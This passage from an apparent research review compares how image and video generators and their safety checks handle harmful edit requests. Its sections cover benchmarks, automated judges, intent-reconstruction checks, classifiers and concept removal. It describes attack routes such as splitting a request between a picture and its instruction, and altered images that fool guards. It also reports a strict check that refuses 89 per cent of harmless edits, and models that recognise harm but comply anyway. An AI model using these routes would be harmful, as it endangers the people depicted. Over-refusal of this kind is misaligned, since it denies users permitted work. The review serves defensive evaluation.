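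Another matched test found much smaller gaps. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote 781 harmful targets for *UniSAFE* and presented them as text requests, as edits to one picture and as combinations of several pictures. OpenAI's GPT-5 produced harmful results for 26.4 per cent of the text requests, 29.0 per cent of the edits and 34.8 per cent of the combinations. Google's Gemini 2.5 did so for 44.0, 51.6 and 43.5 per cent. Several open models produced harmful results more often from text requests than from edits, including Qwen-Image, at 73.1 against 57.4 per cent.

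Ye and colleagues also found large gaps when they counted only harmful results, so the way of counting cannot explain the disagreement. The wording of the requests is a more likely reason. Lee and colleagues avoided targets so explicit that a simple filter would refuse them, whereas the text requests in SI2ESBench stated the whole harmful edit. A strong text filter catches blatant wording, so moving the request into a picture can let many more harmful edits through. The move makes less difference when the wording is subtle or the filter catches little. The jump from 18.0 to 59.5 per cent for GPT Image 2 therefore reflects both how well OpenAI filters text and how poorly its system handled pictures.

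### Requests let through and harm done

In the divided condition, Alibaba's and OpenAI's editors produced seriously harmful pictures at the same rate, about 62 per cent, even though Alibaba's accepted 91.4 per cent of requests and OpenAI's 68.3 per cent. Many of the extra requests that Alibaba's editor accepted led to botched or harmless edits.

A control test by Ye and colleagues shows the difference between the two measures even more clearly. They removed the part of the input that carried the harmful content and sent the rest to GPT Image 2. The bypass rate rose to 95.8 per cent, because there was little left to refuse, but the high-risk ratio fell to 8.5 per cent. Judged by the bypass rate alone, the attack would seem to have become more effective.

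The high-risk ratio also has a weakness, because a model can get a lower ratio by editing poorly. The three downloadable models in the study had no filters, so their bypass rate was 100 per cent by construction, but their high-risk ratios ranged from 54 to 75 per cent. The difference comes from how well each model understood and carried out the edit. An editor can therefore appear less safe as its skill improves, even if its filters stay the same.

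Averages over a whole benchmark also hide large differences between kinds of harm. GPT Image 2 accepted all the divided requests to tamper with records and 98.8 per cent of those for medical misinformation. It accepted 7.0 per cent of the requests in the child abuse category, 3.2 per cent of those for non-consensual intimate imagery and 2.1 per cent of those for hate and extremism. Nano Banana Pro also accepted all the record-tampering requests and very few in the child abuse and intimate imagery categories. The other two commercial editors accepted most requests even in several of the most serious categories.

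Hou and colleagues found something similar for requests to tamper with evidence. Nano Banana Pro accepted all of these requests and GPT Image 1.5 accepted 92.3 per cent. Falsified records look ordinary, so checks for recognisably forbidden content would miss them. Companies may also prioritise blocking child abuse imagery over altered receipts because they have stronger legal and moral reasons to do so. The tests cannot separate these explanations.

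The bypass rate also depends on the mix of cases. Record tampering, medical misinformation, other visual misinformation and disgusting or frightening imagery make up 63 per cent of SI2ESBench, and GPT Image 2 was weak on all four. Giving each of the ten categories equal weight would lower its bypass rate from 68.3 to 52.7 per cent. Nobody knows the mix of harmful requests that real users send, so neither figure is more correct.

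### How far to trust an automated judge

The bypass rate measures how often the system returns an image, so calculating it requires no judgement about the image itself. The high-risk ratio requires examining thousands of images, so the researchers used multimodal models to score each result for harm from 1 to 5 and classify it as a valid edit or not. A valid edit with a score of 4 or 5 counts as high-risk.

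The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of editor. Hou and colleagues had five models score the same sample of edited pictures, and the high-risk ratio ranged from 27.8 to 88.0 per cent depending on the model. The ratio was 75.1 per cent when people scored the pictures and 75.0 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro, the judge chosen for the main results. Agreement on individual pictures was looser, with a kappa of 0.67, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

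The instructions for that judge also pushed scores upwards, because they called for considering a higher harm score for any edit above the lowest of three risk levels. Since 11 of the 15 categories are above that level, a picture could cross the threshold of 4 partly because of its category. One of the editors that Gemini 3 Pro scored was also made by the same company as Gemini. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, cite research showing that such judges can favour their own outputs, but it is unknown whether this happened here.

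In Ye and colleagues' study, three people and the main judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, rated the same 350 edited pictures. The people's consensus was that 265 were high-risk. The judge flagged 253 of those, along with 13 of the other 85. Its 12 misses and 13 false alarms nearly cancelled out, so it rated 76.0 per cent of the pictures high-risk, compared with 75.7 per cent for the people.

That balance depends on how common harm is in the sample. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation:

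reported rate = s · h + f · (1 − h)

Here h is the true share of harmful results, s is the share of harmful results that the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless results that it flags. For this judge, s is 253/265, or 0.955, and f is 13/85, or 0.153. If h were 10 per cent, the reported rate would be 0.955 × 0.10 + 0.153 × 0.90, or 23 per cent. So a judge that performs well on a set of mostly harmful pictures could more than double the reported rate of harmful results for a well-protected system.

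The same relation, applied in reverse, can correct the published results. For GPT Image 2, the high-risk ratio rises from 16.0 to about 16.5 per cent for text-only requests, from 55.1 to about 57.4 per cent for picture-only requests, and from 62.1 to about 64.5 per cent for divided requests. Errors of this size cannot explain the gap between text-only and picture-only requests.

The correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors in all three conditions, which may not be true. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time. The judge is right about 80 per cent of the outputs from each, but it raises more false alarms on one and misses more failures on the other. The reported failure rates are therefore 60 and 46 per cent, a difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's error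 rates separately for each system and each type of attack. Ye and colleagues report their judge's error rates only for all seven editors combined, and only in the divided condition.

Studies of automated judges on other material also give reason for caution. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges of text answers become less reliable when the attack or the tested model changes. In *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), three automated judges frequently disagreed about the same request or response. Averaging several judges' scores may help. When Lee and colleagues averaged the scores of three judges, the results had a correlation of 0.962 with the average ratings of three people. This suggests that the averaged scores rank results by severity much as people do, but the correlation could be high even if every score were too harsh.

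### What a fixed set of cases can establish

Although a single harmful picture proves that a system can produce one, a test that finds none proves much less, especially in a small category. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how many requests a test needs before a clean result is informative. If 1 per cent of requests in a category lead to harm, a test of 299 requests will still find none about 5 per cent of the time (0.99^299 is about 0.05). A smaller test would miss the harm more often.

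SI2ESBench has only 31 cases of non-consensual intimate imagery. GPT Image 2 let one through, which is consistent with a true bypass rate anywhere from 0.1 to 17 per cent. This uncertainty is a serious limitation because even rare failures in this category do great harm. The large gaps between conditions are far too wide to be due to chance, but the difference between Google's 24.2 and OpenAI's 22.4 per cent on neutral edits is small enough to ignore.

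Besides size, Kaur sets two other conditions for drawing conclusions about real use. The test requests must resemble the ones a system will receive, and good results must carry over to requests outside the test. Developers can tune a filter to a published benchmark without making it better at handling new cases. The visual benchmarks may be particularly fragile. In a trial on only seven cases, Hou and colleagues found that superficial changes to how the requests looked could alter the ranking of the editors.

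The image benchmarks count one result per request, so they probably understate what a user could obtain by resubmitting. Chouldechova and colleagues submitted 160 plain harmful prompts up to 50 times each to an older text model, and 83 per cent of the prompts succeeded at least once. An earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported a 31 per cent success rate for a single attempt.

Products also change between tests. OpenAI's bypass rate for written requests fell from 46.8 per cent with GPT Image 1.5 in the IESBench subset to 18.0 per cent with GPT Image 2 in SI2ESBench. For requests in a picture, it fell from 71.7 to 59.5 per cent. This could be progress, or the newer benchmark could contain cases that are easier to refuse. Nano Banana Pro is a rough control because it was tested under the same name both times. Its rate fell by 8 points for written requests and by 18 for requests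 in a picture. OpenAI's 28.8-point drop for written requests is much larger and probably reflects a real improvement, but its 12.2-point drop for requests in a picture is smaller than the control's and could be due to the benchmark alone. Even this comparison is uncertain, because Google may have updated its filters between the tests.

Researchers designed the requests in both adversarial benchmarks to be harmful, and 659 of the 766 source pictures in SI2ESBench came from an image generator. GPT Image 2's bypass rate of 68.3 per cent applies to SI2ESBench and does not measure how many harmful requests get through in ordinary use of OpenAI's tools, with which people make billions of pictures.

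## Experiments on checks that read the picture and the instruction together

Outsiders cannot examine how OpenAI analyzes pictures and prompts together, so the detailed evidence on this kind of moderation comes from academic groups that built their own checks, mostly around open models. These checks stop many harmful requests that a text filter would miss, but some also refuse so many harmless requests that a company could hardly use them.

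### Reconstructing the edit

This kind of check works out which edit the user is requesting from everything they supplied, including the typed words, the source picture and any marks or extra pictures. It then judges that edit against the company's policy, and the image model starts work only if the edit passes.

The distinctive step is working out what edit the user wants, which Ye and colleagues call editing-intent reconstruction. They divide an edit into the thing to change, the action and the intended result. For a photograph on which the user has circled one chair and written "blue", the reconstruction might be "the chair by the window; recolour; blue". For the shop receipt it would be "the total; replace; 84". A language model can judge such a description much as it would judge a typed request, even if the user typed none of it.

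Open models often need an added check that reads the picture and the instruction together. Many have one part that interprets the request and another that draws the picture. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, found that this split makes it difficult for the models to refuse, because the drawing part produces a picture whatever the request is.

### Four versions of the check

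The simplest check extracts any writing from the picture, adds it to the prompt and runs a text classifier on the combined text. A second check is a separate guard that uses a vision-language model to describe the requested edit and a text classifier to judge the description.

The third version, introspection, comes from Hou and colleagues. The open Qwen editor already contains a vision-language model that interprets the user's inputs before the drawing starts. Hou and colleagues also asked that model whether the edited picture would be safe, appropriate and legal. This check needs no second model and can reuse the calculations already done on the inputs.

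Ye and colleagues extended introspection into a fourth version, the explicit breakdown, in which the editor's language component must fill in the three parts of the edit and predict the result before giving a verdict.

They tested all four checks on the 766 harmful edits in SI2ESBench, using two forms of each request. In the picture-only form, the picture contained the whole request as readable text. In the divided form, the request was split between the picture and the instruction, and the picture conveyed its part graphically. The table gives the percentage of requests that each check rejected and, for the divided form, the time it added.

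| Check | Written in the picture | Conveyed graphically | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 78.2 | 4.1 | 1.8 seconds |
| Separate guard | 70.0 | 65.0 | 1.2 seconds |
| Introspection | 76.1 | 68.4 | 5.7 seconds |
| Explicit breakdown | 96.0 | 93.1 | 4.4 seconds |

Text extraction caught about 600 of the written requests but only about 31 of the 766 graphical ones, which contained no text to read. The other three checks' detection rates fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points, which is good evidence that they interpret pictures as well as read the writing in them.

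The comparison between the separate guard and the two self-checks is less informative because the experiment doesn't include a larger separate guard, which might do better. The guard it tested consisted of two small models, with about 2 and 4 billion weights, while Hou and colleagues describe the Qwen editor's own language component as an 8-billion-weight model.

A check's rejection rate also varies from one test to another. Hou and colleagues added introspection to the open Qwen editor and tested it on their benchmark, where every request is contained in a picture. The high-risk ratio fell from 90.3 to 61.7 per cent and the bypass rate from 100 to 66.9 per cent, which means introspection stopped a third of the requests. In Ye and colleagues' test, which used different cases and another release of the editor, it stopped three quarters of such requests.

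Hou and colleagues also ran a smaller test that mixed attacks with harmless requests, in which introspection recognised 75 per cent of the attacks. When the model didn't write out its reasoning before answering, it recognised only about half, roughly what guessing would achieve. The check was weakest on fabricated or misleading content. Hou and colleagues explain that recognising such content takes broad, current knowledge of the world, which a fairly small model lacks.

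### How much the breakdown adds

The explicit breakdown rejected 24.7 percentage points more of the graphical requests than introspection did. To find out why, Ye and colleagues tested an intermediate version that described the whole edit in a single field and kept the breakdown's rule for deciding what is safe. It rejected 86.3 per cent, so splitting the description into three parts accounts for the last 6.8 points. The other 17.9 points could come from reconstructing the edit or from the decision rule, which was stricter than introspection's.

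Under that rule, the model had to refuse unless the result was definitely safe, and it could not assume that the user had permission or a good purpose. The inputs almost never prove permission, so the model has grounds to refuse almost any edit to a picture of a document or a person, even the plumber's correction to his own quote.

Ye and colleagues measured the effect on 100 harmless requests, which kept the source pictures and the divided format of the harmful cases but replaced each harmful edit with a harmless one. The strict breakdown accepted 11 requests, and introspection accepted 44.

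They then relaxed both checks. Under the new rule for the breakdown, a lack of proven permission was not in itself a reason to refuse. The relaxed breakdown accepted 60 harmless requests and rejected 66.8 per cent of the harmful ones, while relaxed introspection accepted 55 and rejected 48.7 per cent.

The strict breakdown refused 93.1 per cent of harmful requests, but it also refused 89 per cent of harmless ones. With only 100 harmless cases, chance alone could produce a gap that small. A program that refused nine requests in ten at random would have done almost as well.

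The relaxed breakdown is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, refusing 66.8 per cent of harmful requests and 40 per cent of harmless ones. It is also the best evidence for breaking the edit down, because it caught almost the same share of harmful requests as the original introspection check (68.4 per cent) while accepting 60 harmless requests instead of 44.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 requests

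Harmful requests may be rarer in everyday use than in either test set. Suppose an editing system receives 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the checks perform as they did in the tests.

| Check | Harmful requests stopped (of 10) | Harmless requests refused (of 990) | Harmless refusals for each harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict breakdown | 9.3 | 881 | 95 |
| Relaxed breakdown | 6.7 | 396 | 59 |
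| Original introspection | 6.8 | 554 | 81 |
| Relaxed introspection | 4.9 | 446 | 91 |
| Refusing at random | Any number | 99 times that number | 99 |

The strict breakdown lets through fewer than one in ten harmful requests, but only 109 of the 990 harmless users get their edit. The relaxed version lets through 3.3 in ten harmful requests, and 594 of the harmless users get their edit.

The strict rule stops 2.6 more harmful requests than the other setting but refuses 485 more harmless ones, or about 184 for each extra harmful request stopped. A company should prefer it only if it considers missing a harmful request more than 184 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. It may well think so for child abuse imagery, but surely not for a changed date on a party invitation, so using a single setting for every kind of edit makes little sense.

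The last column of the table follows a general rule:

harmless refusals per harmful request stopped = f · (1 − p) / (s · p)

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, s is the share of harmful requests the check refuses, and f is the share of harmless requests it refuses. If only 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, the figure for the relaxed breakdown would rise from 59 to about 600, even though the check itself would be no worse.

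These figures probably overstate how often the check would refuse ordinary users' harmless requests. The harmless requests in the test had an unusual divided format and used pictures chosen for harmful edits, so they resembled attacks more than a request to brighten a holiday photograph does. The sample was also small, so an acceptance rate of 60 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 50 to 69 per cent. A trial on a large sample of everyday requests would settle how often the relaxed check refuses them, and it would be easy to run.

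The benefit of a check also depends on what the editor would have produced without it. The open Qwen editor turned 54.3 per cent of the harmful requests into valid and seriously harmful pictures when there was no check, and 2.3 per cent with the strict breakdown.

### Different blind spots

GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro accepted every divided request to tamper with records, but the Qwen editor with the strict breakdown accepted only 5.6 per cent. A check that describes the edit as "replace the total" can detect the problem even if it finds nothing forbidden in either picture.

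The pattern was reversed for hate and extremism, where the defended Qwen editor let through 12 of 48 requests and GPT Image 2 let through 1. In the child abuse category, the defended editor let through 9 of 43 requests and GPT Image 2 let through 3. The defended editor let these harmful requests through even though its check refused nearly nine in ten harmless ones.

Companies have specialised detectors and databases for some of this material, while a small general-purpose model may not recognise an extremist symbol or the significance of an edit to a child's picture. Running both kinds of check is the obvious remedy. Ye and colleagues tested the breakdown on an editor with no other filters, so their results don't measure how much it would add to a commercial system or how many more harmless requests would be refused if both were used.

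### Joint guards for video

Image-to-video generators pose a similar problem, because the user uploads a picture and the model determines what happens next. Guards for these systems were trained on more data than the checks for image editing, and some do better on harmless requests.

*ConceptGuard* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that converts the picture and the text into numbers, uses each to adjust the weight given to the other, and compares the result with a list of 200 unsafe concepts. Across tests in which the text, the picture or both were unsafe, it classified 97.6 per cent of requests correctly. When the picture was unsafe but the text was safe, its accuracy was 94.4 per cent, compared with 83.7 per cent for a much larger general-purpose vision-language model. A method that used only the text scored 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

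The detector also reached 96.0 per cent on a benchmark it had not trained on. But every harmful request in these tests contained a picture or an instruction that was unsafe by itself. The results therefore show that a joint guard can detect an unsafe input of either kind, but not whether it can recognise edit-dependent harm, where each input is safe by itself.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 11,024 attacks on generators that accept text, pictures, sound and video. It includes 1,450 attacks of the harder kind, in which each input is harmless alone. Eight existing guards had a recall between 9.7 and 71.5 per cent, though the lowest scores were partly due to some guards being unable to read every kind of input. A new guard, PerceptGuard, had a recall of 86.1 per cent overall and 85.2 per cent on requests made of text and a picture.

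PerceptGuard learns from explicit rules about how the risk of a whole request relates to the risks of its parts. If r is the risk score of the whole request and r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores of the parts, training pushes the scores towards these relations:

- When harmless parts combine into something harmful, r ≥ max(r₁, r₂, …) + 0.2.
- When one part is harmful and the others are harmless, r ≥ (score of the harmful part) − 0.05.
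- When the parts and the whole are all harmless, r ≤ max(r₁, r₂, …) + 0.05.

The first rule teaches the guard that a combination can be more harmful than any of its parts. The second prevents harmless material from hiding a harmful input. When Jiang and colleagues added harmless inputs to a fixed harmful one, the recall of two existing guards fell from 79 to 60 per cent and from 73 to 56 per cent. The third rule discourages false alarms.

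PerceptGuard had a recall of 71.4 per cent when trained only on safe and unsafe labels. Adding the three rules raised recall to 76.2 per cent, training the model to explain its verdicts raised it to 82.2, and adding labels for how each request disguised its purpose raised it to 86.1. In use, the guard saves time by giving its verdict without writing out an explanation.

PerceptGuard raised false alarms on 8.6 per cent of 550 harmless requests, compared with 10.2 and 24.0 per cent for the two strongest existing guards. If its rates held for the hypothetical 1,000 requests, it would stop 8.6 of the 10 harmful ones and refuse about 85 harmless ones, or 10 for each harmful request stopped, which is far better than any of the editing checks. The two studies used different harmless requests, however, and some of the gap may arise because PerceptGuard's were easier. Still, the result suggests that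 a joint check need not refuse as large a share of harmless requests as Ye and colleagues observed.

A third approach gives the video model examples to learn from. In *VPA-Guard*, Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) stored 42 known attacks, each with an explanation of why it leads to harm. For each new request, software finds the stored attacks that are most similar in picture and text together, and shows them to the video model along with the request.

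| Video model | Bypass rate without the defence | Bypass rate with it | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 (Google) | 74.8 | 42.2 | 15.6 |
| Hailuo (MiniMax) | 81.2 | 44.9 | 13.3 |
| Kling 2.6 (Kuaishou) | 99.6 | 61.2 | 8.9 |
| Wan 2.7 (Alibaba) | 100.0 | 50.2 | 13.3 |

The defence removed between 39 and 50 per cent of the successful bypasses. With it in place, an average of 12.8 per cent of harmless requests were refused. That rate seems moderate, but the test had only 45 harmless requests, so Veo's 15.6 per cent amounts to 7 refusals. The defence barely worked on attacks that controlled the camera's movement, and Veo accepted slightly more of those with the defence than without it.

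The 42 stored attacks also cover every attack format and risk category in the benchmark, which gives the defence an advantage it would not have against a new kind of attack. Sun and colleagues try to address this by having a model analyse each failure and add it to the collection. But the collection grows only when another check detects that a finished video is harmful, so the defence still depends on a good output classifier.

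### From recognising a problem to refusing it

Lee and colleagues asked multimodal models to judge their own results and compared the answers with those of outside judges. Most of the leading models agreed with the judges only about 60 per cent of the time, and some recognised that a request was harmful but carried it out anyway. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused to make an image, the refusal always came from the system around the model and never from the model itself, although GPT-5 often declined in its own words when asked for text.

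The same gap exists where safety isn't at stake. *Visual Abstention in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) tested impossible edits, where the system should explain the problem and produce no picture. Having a separate vision-language model read the request first helped the system notice impossible edits more often, but it still didn't refuse them reliably, and it became worse at possible edits. An editing system therefore needs to block generation when the verdict is negative, rather than just pass the verdict to the image model as more text.

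The verdict also depends on the policy, which differs between companies and changes over time. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, had people label the same set of pictures under five written policies. The share labelled unsafe ranged from none under the most permissive policy to 59 per cent under the strictest. Existing guards that had learned one policy did much worse when given another. These guards judged single pictures, not edits, but a check that reconstructs an edit correctly could fail in the same way when it judges the result against a new policy. A company that rewrote even one paragraph of its policy, for example on political pictures, would have to test the guard again.

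### Attackers who know the defence

All these studies tested their defences against fixed collections of attacks. Real attackers can experiment, learn what a check catches and try something else. A change in the form of the same harmful edits cut text extraction's rejection rate from 78.2 to 4.1 per cent. Introspection held up much better, but Ye and colleagues had not designed the new form to defeat it.

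Ma and colleagues tested their detector on text that an automated attack had altered, and its accuracy hardly changed. However, that attack targeted image generators and used no knowledge of the detector. PerceptGuard did well on disguised requests after training on labelled examples of the same kinds of disguise. Neither result shows how well these systems would work against someone who adapts to them. Searches of the literature found no test in which attackers who knew how an editing-intent check worked tried to get past it.

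Introspection and the explicit breakdown both ask the model an extra question before it draws, and leave its weights unchanged. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can therefore remove the question. The checks can still protect an online service that uses an open model.

An attacker may also want a guard to refuse harmless requests. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, a 2026 paper on guards that read pictures and text, describes an attacker who imperceptibly alters harmless pictures so that a guard classes them as unsafe, then spreads them online. Anyone who uploads one gets a refusal, whatever they type with it. According to the paper, the attack requires full access to the guard's weights, which is realistic for guards that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision.

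## Laboratory tests of output classifiers and of removing concepts from models

Researchers can test a downloadable classifier or model apart from the system around it and examine its internals when it fails. Such tests supply most of the detailed public evidence on two defences: output classifiers and concept removal, which means changing a model's weights so that it no longer produces a given kind of content. The classifiers are fairly good at recognising sexual pictures and much worse at recognising hateful ones. Most removal methods suppress a concept when a user types its name, but often fail when a picture supplies it.

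### How an output classifier reaches a verdict

The safety checker released with Stable Diffusion is a simple early example. It relies on CLIP, the network that the reference-image adapter also uses, which converts pictures and phrases into lists of numbers. A picture and a phrase that describes it get similar lists. The checker has stored lists for 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", and blocks a finished picture x if

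cos(f(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ for any concept i

Here f(x) is the list of numbers for the picture, cᵢ is the list for a concept, cos measures how closely the two point in the same direction, and τᵢ is a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more pictures that are harmless. The checker can only block pictures that resemble one of its concepts. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) could test it on only one of their 11 categories, sexual content.

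Other classifiers learn from labelled examples. The developers of NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, trained it from scratch on 160,000 pictures. Newer classifiers are vision-language models that check a picture against a written policy. They cover many more kinds of harm but cost more to run. In 2024, classifying 1,000 pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4V took about 50 minutes and cost $20. At that rate, checking 4 billion pictures a week would cost $80 million a week.

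### How accurate classifiers are

UnsafeBench contains 10,146 pictures, about half of them from the web and half from a gallery of AI-made pictures. Qu and colleagues labelled them by hand, using the same 2022 OpenAI policy that supplied the categories for EditSafetyBench. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pictures that really are violations:

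F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1. These are the scores for sexual content.

| Classifier | Pictures from the web | AI-made pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW Detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

NudeNet and the NSFW Detector were trained on real-world pictures and did worse on AI-made ones. MultiHeaded, trained only on AI-made pictures, did worse on real-world ones. Much of the difficulty came from painted or drawn styles, which are common in AI galleries and rare in the older training data. Scores on edited photographs probably fall between those for real-world and AI-made pictures, since most of an edited photograph may still be the user's original.

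Hateful pictures were much harder to detect. GPT-4V caught 86 per cent of them but also flagged 42.5 per cent of the harmless pictures in that category. Given its F1 score of 0.423, only about 28 per cent of the pictures it flagged were hateful. Q16, an older classifier built on CLIP, raised fewer false alarms (16.6 per cent) but caught only 69 per cent of the hateful pictures. Both missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. The harmless pictures came from searches for unsafe keywords, so everyday pictures would probably set off fewer false alarms. The human labels were also uncertain, with a kappa of only 0.47.

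SafeGuard-VL, a guard model from Piao and colleagues that anyone can download, has since roughly matched GPT-4V's 2024 result. It scored 0.722 on nine of the UnsafeBench categories, compared with GPT-4V's 0.709 on all 11. Google's ShieldGemma 2 scored 0.473 and Meta's Llama Guard 0.227. SafeGuard-VL was trained first to describe harmful details that an ordinary model leaves out of its captions, and then to apply a policy. Its score for hate was only 0.506.

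Guards that take a policy as input also don't always follow it. QwenGuard, an open guard, scored 0.846 on the benchmark that matched its training and 0.328 when Piao and colleagues gave it five different policies. In one extreme case, a model trained to copy example answers under the most permissive policy labeled every picture safe. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts instead, avoided that collapse. Even so, the best guard averaged 0.494 across the five policies, barely above the 0.487 scored by a general-purpose Qwen model with no safety training.

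The test was deliberately difficult. It used pairs of pictures that differed only in one edited region, where a weapon might have been replaced with a camera. A safety filter for an editing system needs to detect such small differences.

### Altered pictures and retrained classifiers

Qu and colleagues tested image classifiers in the laboratory on specially altered pictures. The classifiers had classified all these pictures correctly before the alteration. Afterwards, five conventional classifiers classified only 29 to 51 per cent of them correctly on average, and two vision-language models 56 to 73 per cent.

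Further training on the ordinary labelled examples in UnsafeBench made one of the vision-language models much more resistant to altered pictures. Its accuracy rose from 67–73 per cent to 95 per cent on altered pictures from the benchmark and 91 per cent on those from another collection, although the researchers counted only pictures that the model had recognised before the alteration. It still misclassified many unaltered pictures, with an F1 of 0.844 on the part of UnsafeBench held back for testing and 0.675 on the other collection.

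These rates apply most directly to checks on input images, because the user controls the upload. An output classifier receives the image the model produces from that upload, so an alteration would have to survive editing or affect it in a way that misleads the classifier.

### Removing a concept from the weights

Filtering leaves the model able to produce an unwanted picture, while concept removal tries to take that ability away without training a new model on cleaner data. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) sorts the removal methods into three families. The first retrains the model to steer away from the concept. One of these methods, ESD, reverses the usual strengthening of a prompt that contains the unwanted word. The second weakens the model's response to the concept in cross-attention, the step that connects words to parts of the picture. The third calculates new weights for that step directly,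 so that "weapon", for example, has the effect of "tool".

All three mainly change how the model responds to a particular word in the prompt. The model may still have learned what a weapon looks like. If an uploaded image puts one into the picture being generated, the model can keep denoising it even if the prompt doesn't contain the word.

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested concept removal on ten harmless concepts, such as aeroplanes and dogs. Before removal, Stable Diffusion produced the named object in 96.1 per cent of pictures. The table shows how often the object appeared after removal, first when the prompt named it and then when only a picture supplied it. In the limited-access test, the testers prepared the picture without using the modified model's weights. The last column shows the full-access results with a defence added.

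| Removal method | Typed name | Picture, limited access | Picture, full access | Full access with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 26.5 | 57.3 | 92.9 | 35.1 |
| UCE | 18.5 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 54.4 |
| Receler | 15.0 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 42.2 |

Receler's developers had trained it to resist cleverly worded prompts, and it did (14.8 per cent). That gave it no protection against pictures.

The figures above 90 per cent come from a test in which the model largely reconstructed the picture it had received, so a user who supplied an aeroplane got much the same aeroplane back. This proves that the model can still draw aeroplanes, but it is weaker evidence that the user gained anything harmful, which would depend on what else had changed in the picture.

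*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) tested modified models by having them complete early, unfinished pictures from the original model. The table gives the share of finished pictures in which a recognition program found the removed object or style, and the share in which it correctly identified unrelated things that the model should still be able to draw.

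| Removal method | Removed concept, typed name | Removed concept, unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appeared to work when tested only with typed names. When given an unfinished picture, the modified models produced the removed concept 3.2 to 62.1 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the unmodified model. Gradient ascent, which makes the model less likely to produce the concept at all, held up best but did the most damage to unrelated concepts. *Erasure or Erosion?* (2026) found similar damage on harmless prompts, where aggressive removal often made models worse at combining several elements in one scene.

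Lu and colleagues also tried inpainting, with part of a picture of the removed concept masked out. The recognition program still found the concept in 62 to 69 per cent of the results, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unmodified model. But the program examined the whole picture, including the part that the model had not repainted, so these figures exaggerate the failure. On a separate measure of the repainted region alone, the new content resembled the concept less than before with every method.

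### Defences that act on the picture

The defence in Weng and colleagues' table, IRECE, needs no retraining. Partway through denoising, it uses cross-attention to find the area that matches the removed concept and replaces that area with fresh noise:

x* = (1 − m) · x + m · noise

The mask m is 1 where the concept seems to be and 0 elsewhere. The model fills the masked area from its surroundings, much as in inpainting, and usually leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. The defence cut the rates by 40 to 58 percentage points, but the object still reappeared in 35 to 54 per cent of the pictures.

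Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, instead retrain the model on pairs of pictures. One picture, x₁, contains the concept, and its twin, x₂, is an edited copy without it, for example with clothes added to a nude figure. The program mixes the first picture with noise z as usual, giving x(t) = α·x₁ + σ·z, but instead of z the model learns to predict

(x(t) − α·x₂) / σ = z + (α/σ) · (x₁ − x₂)

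The extra term is the difference between the twins, so the model learns to treat the concept as another kind of noise and subtract it. The researchers train it both with and without a prompt so that what it learns doesn't depend on a word in the prompt.

In a test that used no text, eight earlier removal methods still let Van Gogh's style return in 46 to 74 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent for the unmodified model. Two of the eight had reduced the rate for typed requests to zero. With VisualErase, a newer method, the style never returned. Across seven kinds of attack, VisualErase let a celebrity's face return in at most 8 per cent of cases and nudity in at most 0.1 per cent, and it hardly changed the quality of other pictures. This is the strongest evidence that removal can work against user-supplied images, but it covers only one style, one celebrity and nudity, and VisualErase's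 developers also developed the text-free test.

A different approach checks the picture while the model is still making it. Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, rearrange the mixing formula to estimate the final picture from an unfinished one:

estimated picture = (x(t) − σ · predicted noise) / α

A detector examines this estimate twice, once when the overall layout has formed and again when details have appeared. If it finds a banned concept, the program steers the remaining rounds towards a replacement. For most of the concepts tested, this reduced the share of pictures containing the concept to under 5 per cent. *SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) likewise locates the unsafe region and suppresses only that. On a standard set of risky prompts, it cut nudity detections from 586 to 55. The best of seven other methods left 111, and the worst raised the number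 to 838.

Both teams tested with text prompts. Their methods should also work with uploads, because they examine the picture while it is being generated, but these results don't measure that. The detection counts also depend on the accuracy of NudeNet, which produced them, and Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flags censored or non-explicit pictures.

### Strengthening the image encoder

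A reference-image adapter uses an encoder to turn the upload into numbers before generation begins, so an encoding error affects the whole generation process. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) found that specially altered reference images raised the share of results flagged as sexual on five models with such adapters from at most 7 per cent to between 77 and 96 per cent.

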